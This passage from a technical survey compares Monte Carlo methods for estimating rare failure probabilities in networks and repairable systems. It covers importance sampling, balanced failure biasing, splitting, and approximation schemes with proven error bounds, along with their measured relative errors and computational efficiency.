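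Only the removal version keeps the logarithm. If one shock has rate ε and another ε², the second becomes vanishingly unlikely to come first as ε shrinks, so p(π) has no lower limit. The anti-shock rates are about ln(1/ε) and 2·ln(1/ε), a ratio of two. Botev and colleagues demonstrate the difference on a network of four links with one shock each. Every route from A to B uses link 1, whose shock has rate ε². Links 3 and 4, with rates of ε, also separate A from B if both fail. Each of these accounts for about ε² of the failure probability, so u is about 2ε². A million runs gave these results:

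| ε | Adding shocks: estimate | Measured relative error per run | Removing shocks: estimate | Measured relative error per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.007 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.0 | 1.997 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 |
| 0.0001 | 1.960 × 10⁻⁸ | 71 | 1.999 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 |
| 0.000001 | 1.000 × 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 2.001 × 10⁻¹² | 1.3 |
| 0.00000001 | 1.000 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0 | 1.998 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.3 |

In the last two rows, adding shocks gives half the right answer with almost no measured error. Link 1's shock comes first in only a fraction ε/2 of the orders, and at ε = 0.000001 a million runs have a 60% chance of containing no such order. Simple failure biasing failed in the same way on the A and B system.

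The necessary and sufficient condition for bounded relative error also matches the one for repairable systems. Suppose an ordering of the shocks has probability Θ(εᵃ), the estimator returns a value of Θ(εᵇ) for that ordering, and u is Θ(εʳ). The relative error is bounded if and only if a + 2b ≥ 2r for every ordering. In the four-link network, r = 2, and the ordering that starts with link 1's shock has a = 1 and b = 1. Then a + 2b = 3, which is less than 2r = 4, so the relative error is unbounded.

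Botev and colleagues also tested a dodecahedron with 48 shocks, one for each link and one for each node except A and B, all with the same rate λ. A node's shock takes down all its links. A can lose each of its three connections through a shock on the link or on the neighbour, so eight sets of three shocks isolate A, and another eight isolate B. The unreliability u is therefore about 16λ³. There are 17,296 ways to choose three shocks out of 48, so the squared relative error of the plain method should tend to 17,296/16 − 1 = 1,080. They measured 993 at λ = 0.001, where u is 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, and 1,047 at λ = 10⁻⁷, where u is 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰. The turnip with anti-shocks reduced this to about 300 at both rates, so a million runs estimated u to within about 2%.

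## When does bounded relative error fail to help?

The proofs in the last two sections are about one fixed system whose parts become more and more reliable. They rely on assumptions about repairs, and they show that some constant bounds the relative error, but not that the constant is small. A real system can violate the assumptions, or satisfy them all and still have a bound so large that no computer could run the number of samples it implies.

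### Loops of likely transitions

Shahabuddin's theorem for balanced failure biasing requires that a repair is possible whenever something is broken. Some maintenance policies, such as deferred repair, deliberately violate this condition. In the example that slowed Gauss–Seidel down, the repairer for one type of unit waits until two have failed, and meanwhile units of the other type repeatedly fail and are repaired. Such a loop is called a high-probability cycle, because the probability of each round does not shrink with ε. According to *Fast simulation of Markov chains with small transition probabilities* (Juneja and Shahabuddin, 2001), models of many common systems contain these cycles, although earlier importance sampling schemes assumed there were none.

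Reijsbergen and colleagues tested the estimators on the most extreme version of that example. The system goes down when all units of either type have failed. Type 2 has three units, which fail one at a time at rate ε, and their repairer starts work immediately. The first type 1 failure has rate ε and any later one has rate ε². The type 1 repairer waits for the second failure and then repairs all the broken units together.

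Half of all cycles begin with a failure of type 1. Units of type 2 then fail and return, round after round. In a fraction of about ε of the rounds, another type 1 unit fails, and the repair that follows usually ends the cycle safely. In a fraction of about ε², all three type 2 units are out at once and the system goes down. The system makes about 1/ε rounds, so

γ ≈ ½ × (1/ε) × ε² = ½ε.

At ε = 0.00001, γ is about 5 in a million, but balanced biasing estimated it at 4 in 10 billion, with a 95% confidence interval of ±58%.

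Each round has two steps, the failure of a type 2 unit and its repair, and balanced biasing gives each step a probability of ½. A round therefore has a probability of ¼ under biasing and close to 1 in the original system, so it multiplies the weight of the run by about 4. Breakdowns after no rounds, one round, two rounds and so on each contribute about ½ε², or 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and γ is the sum of about 100,000 such contributions. But only one run in 64 × 4ʲ breaks down after j rounds, so the 10,000 runs in the test would contain about ten breakdowns after two rounds and probably none after five. The estimate equals about eight of the 100,000 contributions.

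The true variance here is infinite, because a path's contribution to the average squared weight, P²/Q, roughly quadruples with each further round. The ±58% interval reflects only the short paths that occurred in the sample.

| ε | ½ε | Balanced biasing | Juneja and Shahabuddin's scheme | Path-ZVA, dominant paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ (±47%) | 6.1 × 10⁻³ (±62%) | 4.96 × 10⁻³ (±0.33%) |
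| 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ (±57%) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ (±29%) | 4.99 × 10⁻⁴ (±0.13%) |
| 0.0001 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ (±100%) | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ (±41%) | 5.00 × 10⁻⁵ (±0.03%) |
| 0.00001 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ (±58%) | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ (±80%) | 5.00 × 10⁻⁶ (no variance seen) |

Juneja and Shahabuddin's remedy is to bias less inside a loop. Finding the loops would take a separate calculation, so their program uses only the previous step. If that step was likely, the unlikely events at the next step get a total probability of δ instead of one half. With δ = 0.01, as in the test, a run completes another round with probability about 0.98, so it makes about 50 rounds before leaving the loop. This is far closer to the real system's 100,000 rounds than the average of a third of a round under balanced biasing, but at ε = 0.00001 the estimate was still about 140 times too low.

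The remedy worked in a milder version of the test, where type 2 has two units and type 1 units fail at rate ε/50, so the system leaves the loop after about 50 rounds whatever the value of ε. The true probability is about 1.96ε, half of it from breakdowns inside the loop. Juneja and Shahabuddin's intervals contained the true value at all four values of ε that Reijsbergen and colleagues tried, though they extended more than 20% on each side of the estimate. The intervals from balanced biasing missed it every time. At ε = 10⁻⁷, the balanced biasing estimate was 42% too low, with an interval of only ±7%. A good δ depends on how rarely the system leaves the loop, which the user may not know.

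In the milder version at ε = 0.01, Path-ZVA's preparatory step replaces the loop with three direct moves out of the state in which one type 1 unit is waiting. These moves lead to states with a second type 1 unit broken (probability 66%), both type 2 units broken (33%), and two type 1 units and one type 2 unit broken (0.6%).

### Reliability that comes from spares

Balanced biasing can also perform badly on systems that satisfy every assumption of the theorem. Nicola and colleagues describe a network with 20 nodes, five repairers, and one to three components in each link. The components work for only 27 to 40 times as long as a repair takes, but the network is dependable because many routes connect its two end nodes. Balanced biasing was less efficient than ordinary simulation at estimating the network's unavailability.

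*The Balanced Likelihood Ratio Method for Estimating Performance Measures* (Alexopoulos and Shultes, 1998) gives full figures for a smaller network, with 10 nodes, 21 links and two components on each link. A component fails on average after 33 hours, and each of four repairers needs 2.5 hours per repair. The network is down about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the time. Each method's score is the variance times the running time of ordinary simulation, divided by the same product for the method, so a score above 1 means that the method beats ordinary simulation. Balanced biasing scored 0.08, so it needed about 12 times as much computing time as ordinary simulation for the same precision.

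This happens because, at these rates, an average of 3.7 of the 42 components are broken, and all 42 work only 4% of the time. A regeneration cycle lasts about 20 hours and contains about 45 failures and repairs instead of the usual two, so the weights vary widely. Also, when one component is broken, the next event is already another failure 75% of the time, so the usual setting of ρ = ½ would make failures less likely.

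Redundancy causes another problem for Path-ZVA, besides enlarging the region it must explore. Reijsbergen and colleagues note that, unless ε is very small, paths slightly less likely than the dominant ones can be so numerous that together they contribute more than the dominant paths do.

### Balanced likelihood ratios

Alexopoulos and Shultes designed a method that keeps the weights under control however long a cycle lasts. A component must fail before anyone can repair it, so the program can store the factor that each failure contributes to the weight. It then chooses the probability of a later repair to make the repair's factor the reciprocal of the stored one. Together, a failure and the repair paired with it leave the weight unchanged.

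Suppose that one component is broken and that the next event is a second failure with probability 0.02. If a single failure cannot bring the system down, every cycle that ends in breakdown must begin with two failures, so the program can force the second one and store a factor of 0.02. Now suppose the next event would be a repair with probability 0.98. The program multiplies this probability by the stored factor, which lowers it to 0.0196 and raises the probability of a third failure to 0.9804. If the repair happens anyway, its factor is 0.98/0.0196 = 50, which cancels the 0.02. If the third failure happens, the program stores a new factor of 0.02/0.9804, or about 0.02.

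The method drives a system with very reliable components almost straight to failure. When components are less reliable and there are many spares, the stored factors are closer to 1 and the method pushes the system toward failure less strongly. The method does not need a fixed ρ. When failure rates differ by more than a factor of ten, the program keeps a separate list of stored factors for each order of magnitude.

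At any moment, a run's weight is the product of the factors of failures that no repair has cancelled. Each factor is at most 1, so the weight is too, and the average squared weight is at most the average weight, which is γ. Crude Monte Carlo has an average squared value of exactly γ, so the method's variance per run never exceeds that of crude Monte Carlo. Alexopoulos and Shultes also state that the method has bounded relative error if it suitably divides the failure probability among the components. Dividing it in proportion to the failure rates is enough if these are within a factor of ten of each other.

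On the 10-node network the method scored 3.8. A variant that favours failures on a minimum cut gave a narrower confidence interval, but tracking the cuts more than doubled the running time, and the score fell to 2.7. The largest gain came from starting each cycle in a state with exactly three broken components, which raised the score of the variant with cuts to 32. The network is in such a state about 20% of the time, but is fully working only 4% of the time. These cycles are not independent, so ordinary simulation has to supply the starting states, and the confidence interval comes from the averages of 30 large batches of cycles.

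Alexopoulos and Shultes then multiplied all the failure rates by a common factor and compared the scores:

| Failure rates, relative to the original | Balanced biasing | Balanced likelihood ratios with cuts | The same, starting with some components broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 0.009 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 1.00 | 0.08 | 2.7 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 4.9 | 155 | 335 |
| 0.51 | 4.9 | 1,180 | 2,790 |

Balanced biasing overtakes ordinary simulation when the rates fall by about 9%. Its score then levels off at around 5. In theory, its advantage over ordinary simulation should eventually grow without limit, but only at rates beyond those tested.

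The newer method is not always better. On the 36-component computer described at the start, where two failures can stop the machine, balanced biasing did better than balanced likelihood ratios without cuts. Nicola and colleagues report that balanced biasing reduced the total effort for estimating that machine's unavailability by a factor of 415.

### Growing networks

The proofs for networks without repair also hold the network fixed. Botev and colleagues point out that the best methods for networks of moderate size eventually become inefficient as the number of links grows while u stays about the same, unless the network has a special structure.

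Suppose a network of equally reliable links has two smallest cuts of three links each. By the formulas in the previous section, the relative error of plain permutation Monte Carlo rises from 45 with 30 links to about 1,500 with 300.

Cut-based importance sampling has a similar problem with networks in series, where each further dominant cut gets half the share of runs of the one before. With N such cuts, the relative error tends to

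√((1.5 × 2ᴺ − 2)/N² − 1).

Each dodecahedron in series adds two such cuts, so the relative error rises from 1.27 for three dodecahedra to 63 for ten and about 32,000 for twenty. The relative error is bounded in each of these networks.

Tuffin tested the cut-based method on a family of networks in which the number of possible routes between A and B grows with a parameter k. The links became less reliable as k increased, so that u stayed near 10⁻⁸. The last two columns give the measured relative error per run:

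| k | Failure probability of a link | Probability of the most likely cut | Cut-based sampling | Path-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00007 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.33 | 66 |
| 10 | 0.1245 | 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 | 110 |
| 50 | 0.4665 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 31 | 26 |
| 100 | 0.575 | 9.2 × 10⁻²⁵ | 40 | 9.8 |
| 200 | 0.655 | 1.8 × 10⁻³⁷ | 44 | 3.9 |

The most likely cut accounts for about a third of u at k = 2, so it is a good guide to how the network fails, but at k = 200 it accounts for only about two parts in 10²⁹. Almost every failure then happens in some other way, and the altered probabilities steer the runs towards an event that contributes almost nothing to u. The measured value of 44 may be too low, because the cut-based estimate at k = 200 was 0.48 × 10⁻⁸, less than half the path-based estimate of 1.13 × 10⁻⁸.

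### Blending cuts and paths

The path-based method replaces the most likely cut with the most likely working route. The network works if every link on that route works, so the unreliability is at most 1 minus the probability that they all work. At k = 200, this upper limit is 0.95, but the true unreliability is about 10⁻⁸. The method can still work because a constant factor in the approximation cancels, as it does for cuts.

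Since cuts give too low a value and paths too high a value, some mixture of the two is exactly right. *An Adaptive Zero-Variance Importance Sampling Approximation for Static Network Dependability Evaluation* therefore uses

v = α · v_cut + (1 − α) · v_path

at every step, with a weight α between 0 and 1 that it learns from pilot runs. One way to choose α is to take a rough estimate of u and solve for the α that makes v equal to it at the start, before any link has a known state. A more careful way begins with this α and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that lowers the estimated variance.

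Tuffin compared the methods on the transport network of ANTEL, Uruguay's state telephone company. These are the measured relative errors per run:

| Failure probability of a link, q | Cuts only | Paths only | Blend, rough α | Blend, adjusted α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 108 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 103 | 8.4 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 0.0001 | 109 | 25 | 7.2 | 2.8 |

The estimates of u are close to 73q², which suggests that about 73 pairs of links can each disconnect the network by failing. Sampling guided by one cut at a time works badly with this many cuts, even when the links are very reliable. Using paths alone works well at q = 0.01, but the relative error roughly triples each time q falls by a factor of ten, so it appears to be unbounded. The adjusted blend had the lowest error in every row.

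### Generalised splitting

Generalised splitting is the best method Botev and colleagues know of for very large networks with many routes. *Static Network Reliability Estimation via Generalized Splitting* applied it to this problem. The method can handle several thousand links with u below 10⁻¹⁵, and Botev and colleagues used it on models with more than 5,000 shocks.

The method uses the random repair times of permutation Monte Carlo, where the network fails if A and B are still disconnected at time 1. Because this is rare, the program sets intermediate times. It chooses them from pilot runs so that a network still disconnected at one has about an even chance of being disconnected at the next.

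A run begins with one random set of repair times. If the network is still disconnected at the first intermediate time, the program makes two copies and redraws the repair times in each, link by link. If repairing a link before the intermediate time would connect A and B, its new repair time must be later than the intermediate time. Otherwise the program draws it freely. The program copies and redraws in the same way for each copy still disconnected at the next intermediate time, and so on. With L levels, the estimate is the number of copies still disconnected at time 1, divided by 2ᴸ⁻¹. For u = 10⁻⁸, about 27 levels are enough, since 2²⁷ is about 130 million and 1/u is 100 million.

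The copies concentrate wherever the network tends to stay disconnected, without guidance from any cut or path, so it doesn't matter whether a few cuts dominate or billions contribute.

However, the relative error keeps growing as failure becomes rarer. On the dodecahedron, Tuffin lists values of 4.0, 6.2, 7.7 and 8.9 for ε from 0.1 down to 0.0001. The square of each value is about 2 log₂(1/u), where u is the unreliability. If the pattern continues, the relative error has no bound, but a fall in u from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻²⁴ would raise it only from about 9 to about 13. For a small network with very reliable links, such as this one, cut-based sampling is much better.

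### A confidence interval around the wrong number

In most of these failures, the simulation's output showed little sign of a problem. Tuffin gives a more extreme example, a system that has no loops and does have bounded relative error. It has three types of component, with 12 of each, and goes down when fewer than two of any type are working. The three types fail at rates ε, 1.5ε and 2ε². At ε = 0.001, the true probability of breakdown in a cycle is 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸, but balanced biasing gave an estimate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁴⁰. Its estimated variance was 3.2 × 10⁻⁷⁴, which implies a standard deviation of 1.8 × 10⁻³⁷ per run, over a billion times smaller than the true probability.

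Nearly all breakdowns follow one path, on which 11 components of the second type fail in a row. If each broken component is repaired at rate 1, this path has a probability of 0.6 × 11 × (1.5ε)¹⁰, or 3.8 × 10⁻²⁸. With ρ = ½, balanced biasing gives the first failure on the path a probability of ⅓ and each of the other ten a probability of 1/6, so the path occurs about once in 180 million runs. A simulation that never produces this path estimates only the probability of the remaining paths, and its variance estimate omits the path too. Importance sampling based on an approximation of the zero-variance probabilities gave 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸, with a relative error of about 1 per run.

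Bounded relative error concerns the true variance, but a confidence interval uses an estimated one and also assumes that the average of the runs is roughly normally distributed. Tuffin and colleagues set out several properties that describe how well these steps hold up as ε goes to zero. For an estimator X with mean γ and standard deviation σ, these are:

- Asymptotic optimality requires that ln E[X²] / ln γ tends to 2. For crude Monte Carlo the ratio is 1. The relative error may grow, but more slowly than any power of 1/γ.
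- Bounded normal approximation requires that E[|X − γ|³]/σ³ stays below a constant. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, the error made by treating the average of n runs as normal is at most a fixed multiple of this ratio divided by √n.
- Good estimation of the mean requires that the paths contributing most to γ do not become rare under the altered probabilities. Good estimation of the variance requires the same of the paths contributing most to σ².
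- Bounded relative error of the empirical variance requires that the variance estimate has a bounded relative error of its own.

Asymptotic optimality is generally weaker than bounded relative error. If γ shrinks exponentially, the relative error of an asymptotically optimal estimator can still grow like a power of 1/ε. In highly reliable Markovian systems, the two properties are equivalent. There γ has order εʳ and the average squared weight has order εˢ, so the logarithm of the average squared weight divided by log γ tends to s/r. Asymptotic optimality requires this limit to be 2, so s = 2r, which is exactly when the relative error is bounded.

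The remaining properties form a chain for these systems, in which each implies the next and none of the implications works in reverse:

bounded relative error of the empirical variance ⇒ bounded normal approximation ⇒ good estimation of the variance ⇒ bounded relative error ⇒ good estimation of the mean.

The earlier path conditions for bounded relative error, of the estimator and of its variance estimate, are two cases of one rule. A path with original order εᵐ and altered order εᵏ contributes a term of order ε^(pm − (p−1)k) to the average p-th power of the weight. This term must be no larger than order εᵖʳ, so k can be at most p(m − r)/(p − 1). If σ has the same order as γ, the two earlier conditions are the cases p = 2 and p = 4, and p = 3 gives the condition for bounded normal approximation, k ≤ 3(m − r)/2. The limit on k tightens as p grows, so controlling a higher power requires the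 simulation to sample the path more often.

Tuffin and colleagues give an example under simple failure biasing with r = 6 and a path for which m = 14 and k = 12. This value of k just meets the limit of 12 for bounded normal approximation but exceeds the limit of 10⅔ for the empirical variance. As ε shrinks, the error of the normal approximation therefore stays bounded, while the relative error of the variance estimate grows without limit.

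Reijsbergen and colleagues prove that the distance version of Path-ZVA has bounded normal approximation whenever its relative error does not vanish. Balanced biasing has the strongest property in the chain, even on the system with 12 components of each type.

The constants there are too large to help. Because the dominant path occurs once in 180 million runs, the relative error tends to about 13,500 per run, and so does the ratio in the Berry–Esseen bound. With a multiple of 0.8, valid when σ is known, a million runs give a bound of about 11 on the difference between two probabilities, which can never exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 47 billion runs.

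## Can any method guarantee its error on every network?

Bounded relative error applies to one network at a time, and the bound is usually unknown. A fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme, or FPRAS, gives a stronger guarantee that covers every network. The user chooses a tolerance t, such as 10%, and the program returns an estimate within that fraction of the true value with probability at least 3/4. Its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the network and 1/t. An FPRAS has existed since 1995 for the probability that a network breaks apart, and since 2026 for the probability that two given nodes are connected. None is known for two-terminal unreliability, the probability that two given nodes are disconnected, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists.

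### From variance to guarantee

Let r be an upper limit on an estimator's relative error per run. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of 4r²/t² runs misses the true value by more than a relative tolerance t with probability at most 1/4. The program can repeat this batch of runs several times and take the median of the averages. The median misses by more than t only if at least half of the averages do, which quickly becomes unlikely as the number of batches grows. *Network Unreliability in Almost-Linear Time* (Cen, Li and Panigrahi, 2025) relies on this argument, which does not assume that the averages are normally distributed.

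A polynomial-time guarantee therefore follows if r² grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the network. For cut-based importance sampling, the earlier proof shows only that r² is below 2ᵐ, where m is the number of links, and this bound grows exponentially. For the dodecahedron, guaranteeing a 10% tolerance from this bound would take 430 billion runs, far more than the number of link combinations to check.

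*Principled Network Reliability Approximation* describes an algorithm by Dagum and colleagues that measures the variance during the simulation and guarantees the result for any estimator with values between 0 and 1. However, it can need about 1/(t·u) runs even if the true variance is tiny, because it has to allow for rare large values. For example, suppose an estimator returns exactly u in almost every run, but returns 1 with probability t·u. Its average is about (1 + t)u, and detecting the difference from u takes about 1/(t·u) runs, or 5 billion for the dodecahedron at ε = 0.001. A proved limit on what a single run can return rules out such values.

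### Karger's algorithm

Karger, in *A Randomized Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for the All Terminal Network*, considers the probability that any part of a network loses contact with the rest. Suppose that the network has n nodes, that each link fails with probability q, and that the smallest cut has c links. The unreliability is at least qᶜ, the probability that this one cut fails. The algorithm then has two cases:

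- If qᶜ is at least 1/n⁴, crude Monte Carlo needs roughly n⁴/t² runs, which is polynomial.
- If qᶜ is smaller, the program lists the cuts that have nearly as few links as the smallest one, and estimates the probability that at least one of them fails.

The second case works only if there are too few large cuts for their combined failure probability to matter. Karger proves that fewer than n²ᵅ cuts have at most α·c links. When qᶜ is below n⁻⁴, a cut with α·c links fails with probability below n⁻⁴ᵅ, so all the cuts of about that size together contribute at most about n⁻²ᵅ, which falls fast as α grows.

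The proof of the counting bound is short when α is 1. Pick a link at random, merge the nodes at its ends, and repeat until only two nodes remain. The links between those two form a cut of the original network. When r nodes remain, each has at least c links, since otherwise isolating it would give a smaller cut. There are then at least rc/2 links, of which a given smallest cut has c, so the next merger destroys that cut with probability at most 2/r. The cut survives to the end with probability at least

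(1 − 2/n)(1 − 2/(n−1)) ⋯ (1 − 2/3) = 2/(n(n−1)).

Only one cut survives each time, so there are at most n(n−1)/2 smallest cuts. A ring of n nodes reaches this limit because any two of its links form a smallest cut.

The dodecahedron has only 20 smallest cuts, one around each node, while the limit for 20 nodes is 190. At ε = 0.001 and a tolerance of 10%, Karger's formulas require only the 50 cuts with up to four links. The 20 three-link cuts contribute 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to the unreliability, and the 30 four-link cuts add another 0.15% of that.

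Karger uses a method by Karp, Luby and Madras to estimate the probability that at least one listed cut fails. Let S be the sum of the listed cuts' failure probabilities. Each run picks a cut with probability proportional to its failure probability, makes all its links fail, and draws the other links as usual. If N of the listed cuts have failed, the run returns S/N. Dividing by N corrects for the N ways a run could have produced the same set of failed links. No run returns more than S, which is at most the number of listed cuts times the true probability, so r² is at most the number of listed cuts.

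### Faster successors

Karger's algorithm runs in about m·n⁴/t³ time, ignoring logarithms. Later algorithms cut this to about n³ and then n², as Cen and colleagues recount. *Beyond the Quadratic Time Barrier for Network Unreliability* (2023) used importance sampling to reduce it to slightly more than m + n^1.5, and Cen and colleagues reduced it further, to slightly more than m. Any program has to read all m links, so little room for improvement remains.

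When failure is rare, Cen and colleagues sample the cuts instead of listing them. They do this using spanning trees, which are sets of n − 1 links that connect all n nodes without a loop. The tree links that cross a cut fully determine it, and only a few links of a well-chosen tree cross a small cut. The program therefore samples a tree and then a few of its links, and weights the resulting cut accordingly.

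Zheng (2026), in *A Fully Polynomial Randomized Approximation Scheme for Hypergraph Unreliability*, proves a polynomial limit on r² for networks in which one component, such as a shared cable, can join many nodes. These networks can have exponentially many cuts of nearly the smallest size, so listing them all is impractical. The method also works for ordinary links. As in permutation Monte Carlo, every link starts broken and is repaired at a random time. Each group of connected nodes has one node as its representative. When a repair joins two groups, one of their two representatives, chosen at random, drops out. The program picks two nodes before the run and blocks every repair that would make either of them drop out. The two nodes therefore stay in separate groups, and every run ends with a failed network.

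The weight corrects for the blocked repairs. Each of the two protected groups has at least c broken links leading out of it, and repairing any of these links would remove the group's representative half the time. Without the blocking, the chance that neither representative is removed is therefore at most qᶜ. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs of nodes to choose from, so no run returns more than n(n−1)/2 × qᶜ. Since the unreliability is at least qᶜ, r² is below n(n−1)/2. For 20 nodes and a tolerance of 10%, about 76,000 runs are enough at any q.

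### Why two nodes are harder

Karger's method extends to two given nodes A and B if the smallest cut between them has at most a constant multiple of c links. The dodecahedron qualifies, since both c and the smallest cut between any two of its nodes are 3. But other networks can have weakly connected nodes far from the smallest cut between A and B. The counting proof fails there because it requires every node to have about as many links as that cut.

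Suppose 50 separate routes join A and B, each with one intermediate node and two links. Every smallest cut between A and B contains one link from each route, so this 52-node network has 2⁵⁰ of them, or about 10¹⁵. Its unreliability is still easy to compute, because the routes fail independently, which gives (2q − q²)⁵⁰. In other networks, counting the smallest cuts is itself hard.

Feng, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Approximating two-terminal network reliability*, connect this problem to #BIS, the problem of counting the independent sets of a bipartite graph. A bipartite graph has two groups of nodes, with links only between the groups, and an independent set is a set of nodes with no links among them. Following a construction by Provan and Ball, Feng and colleagues turn any bipartite graph into a network. For each link in the graph between a left node x and a right node y, they add links from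 A to x, from x to y, and from y to B. The network's smallest cuts then correspond one to one to the graph's independent sets.

For example, a graph with one right node y linked to two left nodes, x₁ and x₂, has five independent sets: the empty set, the three single nodes, and x₁ with x₂. In the corresponding network, two routes lead from A to y, one through each left node, and two parallel links lead from y to B. The smallest cuts have two links. Four contain one link from each route, and the fifth contains both links at B. The unreliability is therefore close to 5q² when q is small, and dividing it by q² gives the number of independent sets.

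For larger graphs, q must be exponentially small before the smallest cuts dominate. The proof still works when every link fails with the same ordinary probability, because many parallel routes can replace one very reliable link. A program that could guarantee its error on every two-terminal unreliability problem would therefore solve #BIS approximately. Feng and Guo (2023), in *An FPRAS for two terminal reliability in directed acyclic graphs*, had already proved this for networks with one-way links and no loops.

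Nobody has found a polynomial-time approximation for #BIS or proved that approximating it is NP-hard. Researchers conjecture that #BIS and the many problems equivalent to it lie between these two cases. *Approximating #BIS in exp(Õ(n^{1/3})) Time* (Liu and Yin, 2026) gives an algorithm whose running time is exponential only in about the cube root of the number of nodes. *Separations between #BIS and #IS* (Narang, 2026) proves that, when large independent sets carry enough extra weight, a crude approximation is possible in polynomial time on some bipartite graphs but NP-hard on comparable general graphs. Two-terminal unreliability could be harder than #BIS, and Feng and colleagues consider it plausible that approximating two-terminal unreliability is NP-hard.

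If the conjecture holds, no estimator with polynomial-time runs can have a polynomial bound on r² for two-terminal unreliability on all networks. This includes cut-based sampling and the turnip, although their relative error is bounded on each network. The conjecture would also settle, for two terminals, the question Elperin and colleagues asked in 1991, because it would imply that no single constant can bound the turnip's relative error for networks of every size.

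### The probability of staying connected

Reliability and unreliability add up to 1, but an estimate with a small relative error for one can have a large relative error for the other. For the dodecahedron at ε = 0.001, estimating the reliability as 1 is accurate to 2 parts in a billion, but it implies an unreliability of 0, which is useless. Estimating the unreliability to within 10% this way would require estimating the reliability to within 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the running time grows with 1/t², where t is the allowed relative error. Approximating reliability is worthwhile when connection is the rare event, for instance along a long chain of poor links.

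Feng and Guo gave the first direct algorithm with a guarantee for two-terminal reliability in directed networks without loops. It works backwards from B, estimating each node's probability of reaching B. A node reaches B through at least one of its neighbours, so the algorithm again has to estimate the probability that at least one of several overlapping events occurs, which it does by adapting the Karp–Luby method. It reuses its samples because drawing fresh ones at every node would require exponentially many. Amarilli, van Bremen and Meel independently obtained a guarantee for the same problem by translating it into counting the strings that a simple machine accepts.

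For general networks, Feng and colleagues work forwards from A, handling the easily reached nodes first. When a search reaches a node, it stores the set of nodes discovered so far, which is enough to continue from there. The program starts many new searches from these stored sets to estimate the probability of reaching the next, less likely nodes. Like splitting, this reuses partial searches, and the estimate is right on average. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found an earlier, slower algorithm on its own, and Feng and colleagues then developed the new one with heavy use of later models.

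Chen and Liu (2026), in *An FPRAS for Counting Common Bases of Two Matroids*, reach two-terminal reliability by a different route. Matroids are set systems that generalise linear independence. Their method also covers the probability that one node reaches all others along one-way links, and the probability that several separate routes connect two groups of nodes. The table gives the growth of the running times, without constants or logarithms, and the resulting figure for a network with 20 nodes, 30 links and a tolerance of 10%:

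| Method | Networks | Running time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amarilli, van Bremen and Meel | directed, no loops, links that fail half the time | m¹⁹/t⁴ | 10³² |
| Feng and Guo | directed, no loops | n⁶m⁴ × the larger of m⁴ and 1/t⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Chen and Liu | all | m¹³/t² | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Feng and colleagues | directed | nm/t² | 60,000 |
| Feng and colleagues | undirected | m + n²/t² | 40,000 |

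A polynomial time can thus be far longer than the billion steps it takes to check every combination of 30 links.

### Counting with random hashing

*Principled Network Reliability Approximation* takes another approach to unreliability by writing the failure condition as a logical formula and counting its solutions. Each link gets a variable that is true if the link works, and each node gets a variable that represents its colour, black or white. The formula requires that a working link has the same colour at both ends and that A and B have different colours. Such a colouring exists exactly when no working route joins A and B. The program counts each combination of link states once if it allows at least one colouring, however many it allows.

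If every link fails with probability ½, the unreliability is this count divided by 2ᵐ. Other probabilities require extra links. In the paper's example, two routes of two links each join A and B. Three of the links fail with probability ½ and the fourth with probability 3/8. The program replaces the fourth link with a single link and a two-link route in parallel. Each new link fails with probability ½, so the two-link route fails with probability ¾ and the whole replacement fails with probability ½ × ¾ = 3/8. The new network has six links, and 33 of its 64 combinations of working and failed links disconnect A from B, so the unreliability is 33/64.

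Large networks have too many solutions to list, so the program adds conditions such as "an even number of these links work", each applied to a random selection of links. Each condition keeps about half of the solutions. When few enough are left, the program lists them and doubles their number once for each condition. This is random hashing, since the conditions sort all combinations into cells at random and the program examines one cell.

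On the dodecahedron with q = 1/1024, each link becomes ten parallel links that each fail half the time. About 2²⁷¹ of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations then separate A from B, and 265 conditions leave about 64 of them. Any two of these combinations pass the conditions independently, so the variance of the number left is no larger than its mean. The standard deviation is therefore at most about 8, or about 12% of the mean, and taking the median of several repetitions makes a large error unlikely. The precision depends on the number of combinations left rather than on how rare failure is.

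Finding the remaining solutions is a satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard in general. The method therefore runs in polynomial time only if we count each call to a satisfiability solver as one step. Narang notes that in October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case, but this does not provide a polynomial-time solver. In practice, solvers can handle formulas with up to a million variables. The hashing method guarantees its error for two terminals on every network, but not its running time.

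## Which estimators did best once computing time was counted?

Most comparisons so far have counted runs, but a run of one method can take a thousand times as long as a run of another. Suppose a run takes c seconds and has relative error r. In T seconds a program completes T/c runs, and their average has a squared relative error of

r² / (T/c) = r²c / T.

For any T, the method with the smallest relative work-normalised variance, r²c, gives the most precise estimate.

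A method with a smaller variance can be less efficient if its runs take longer. Botev and colleagues timed a million runs of two methods on the dodecahedron with shocks, at λ = 10⁻⁷. Generalised splitting had a squared relative error of 143 per run and took 982 seconds in total, while the turnip with anti-shocks had 311 and took 44 seconds. Multiplying the squared relative error by the time per run gives 0.140 for splitting and 0.014 for the turnip, so the turnip was about ten times as efficient.

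The score used earlier for the 10-node network is the product for crude Monte Carlo divided by the product for the other method. Nicola and colleagues call this the total effort reduction ratio, and other papers call it the work-normalised variance ratio or the efficiency ratio. A score of 100 means crude Monte Carlo needs 100 times as long as the other method to reach the same precision.

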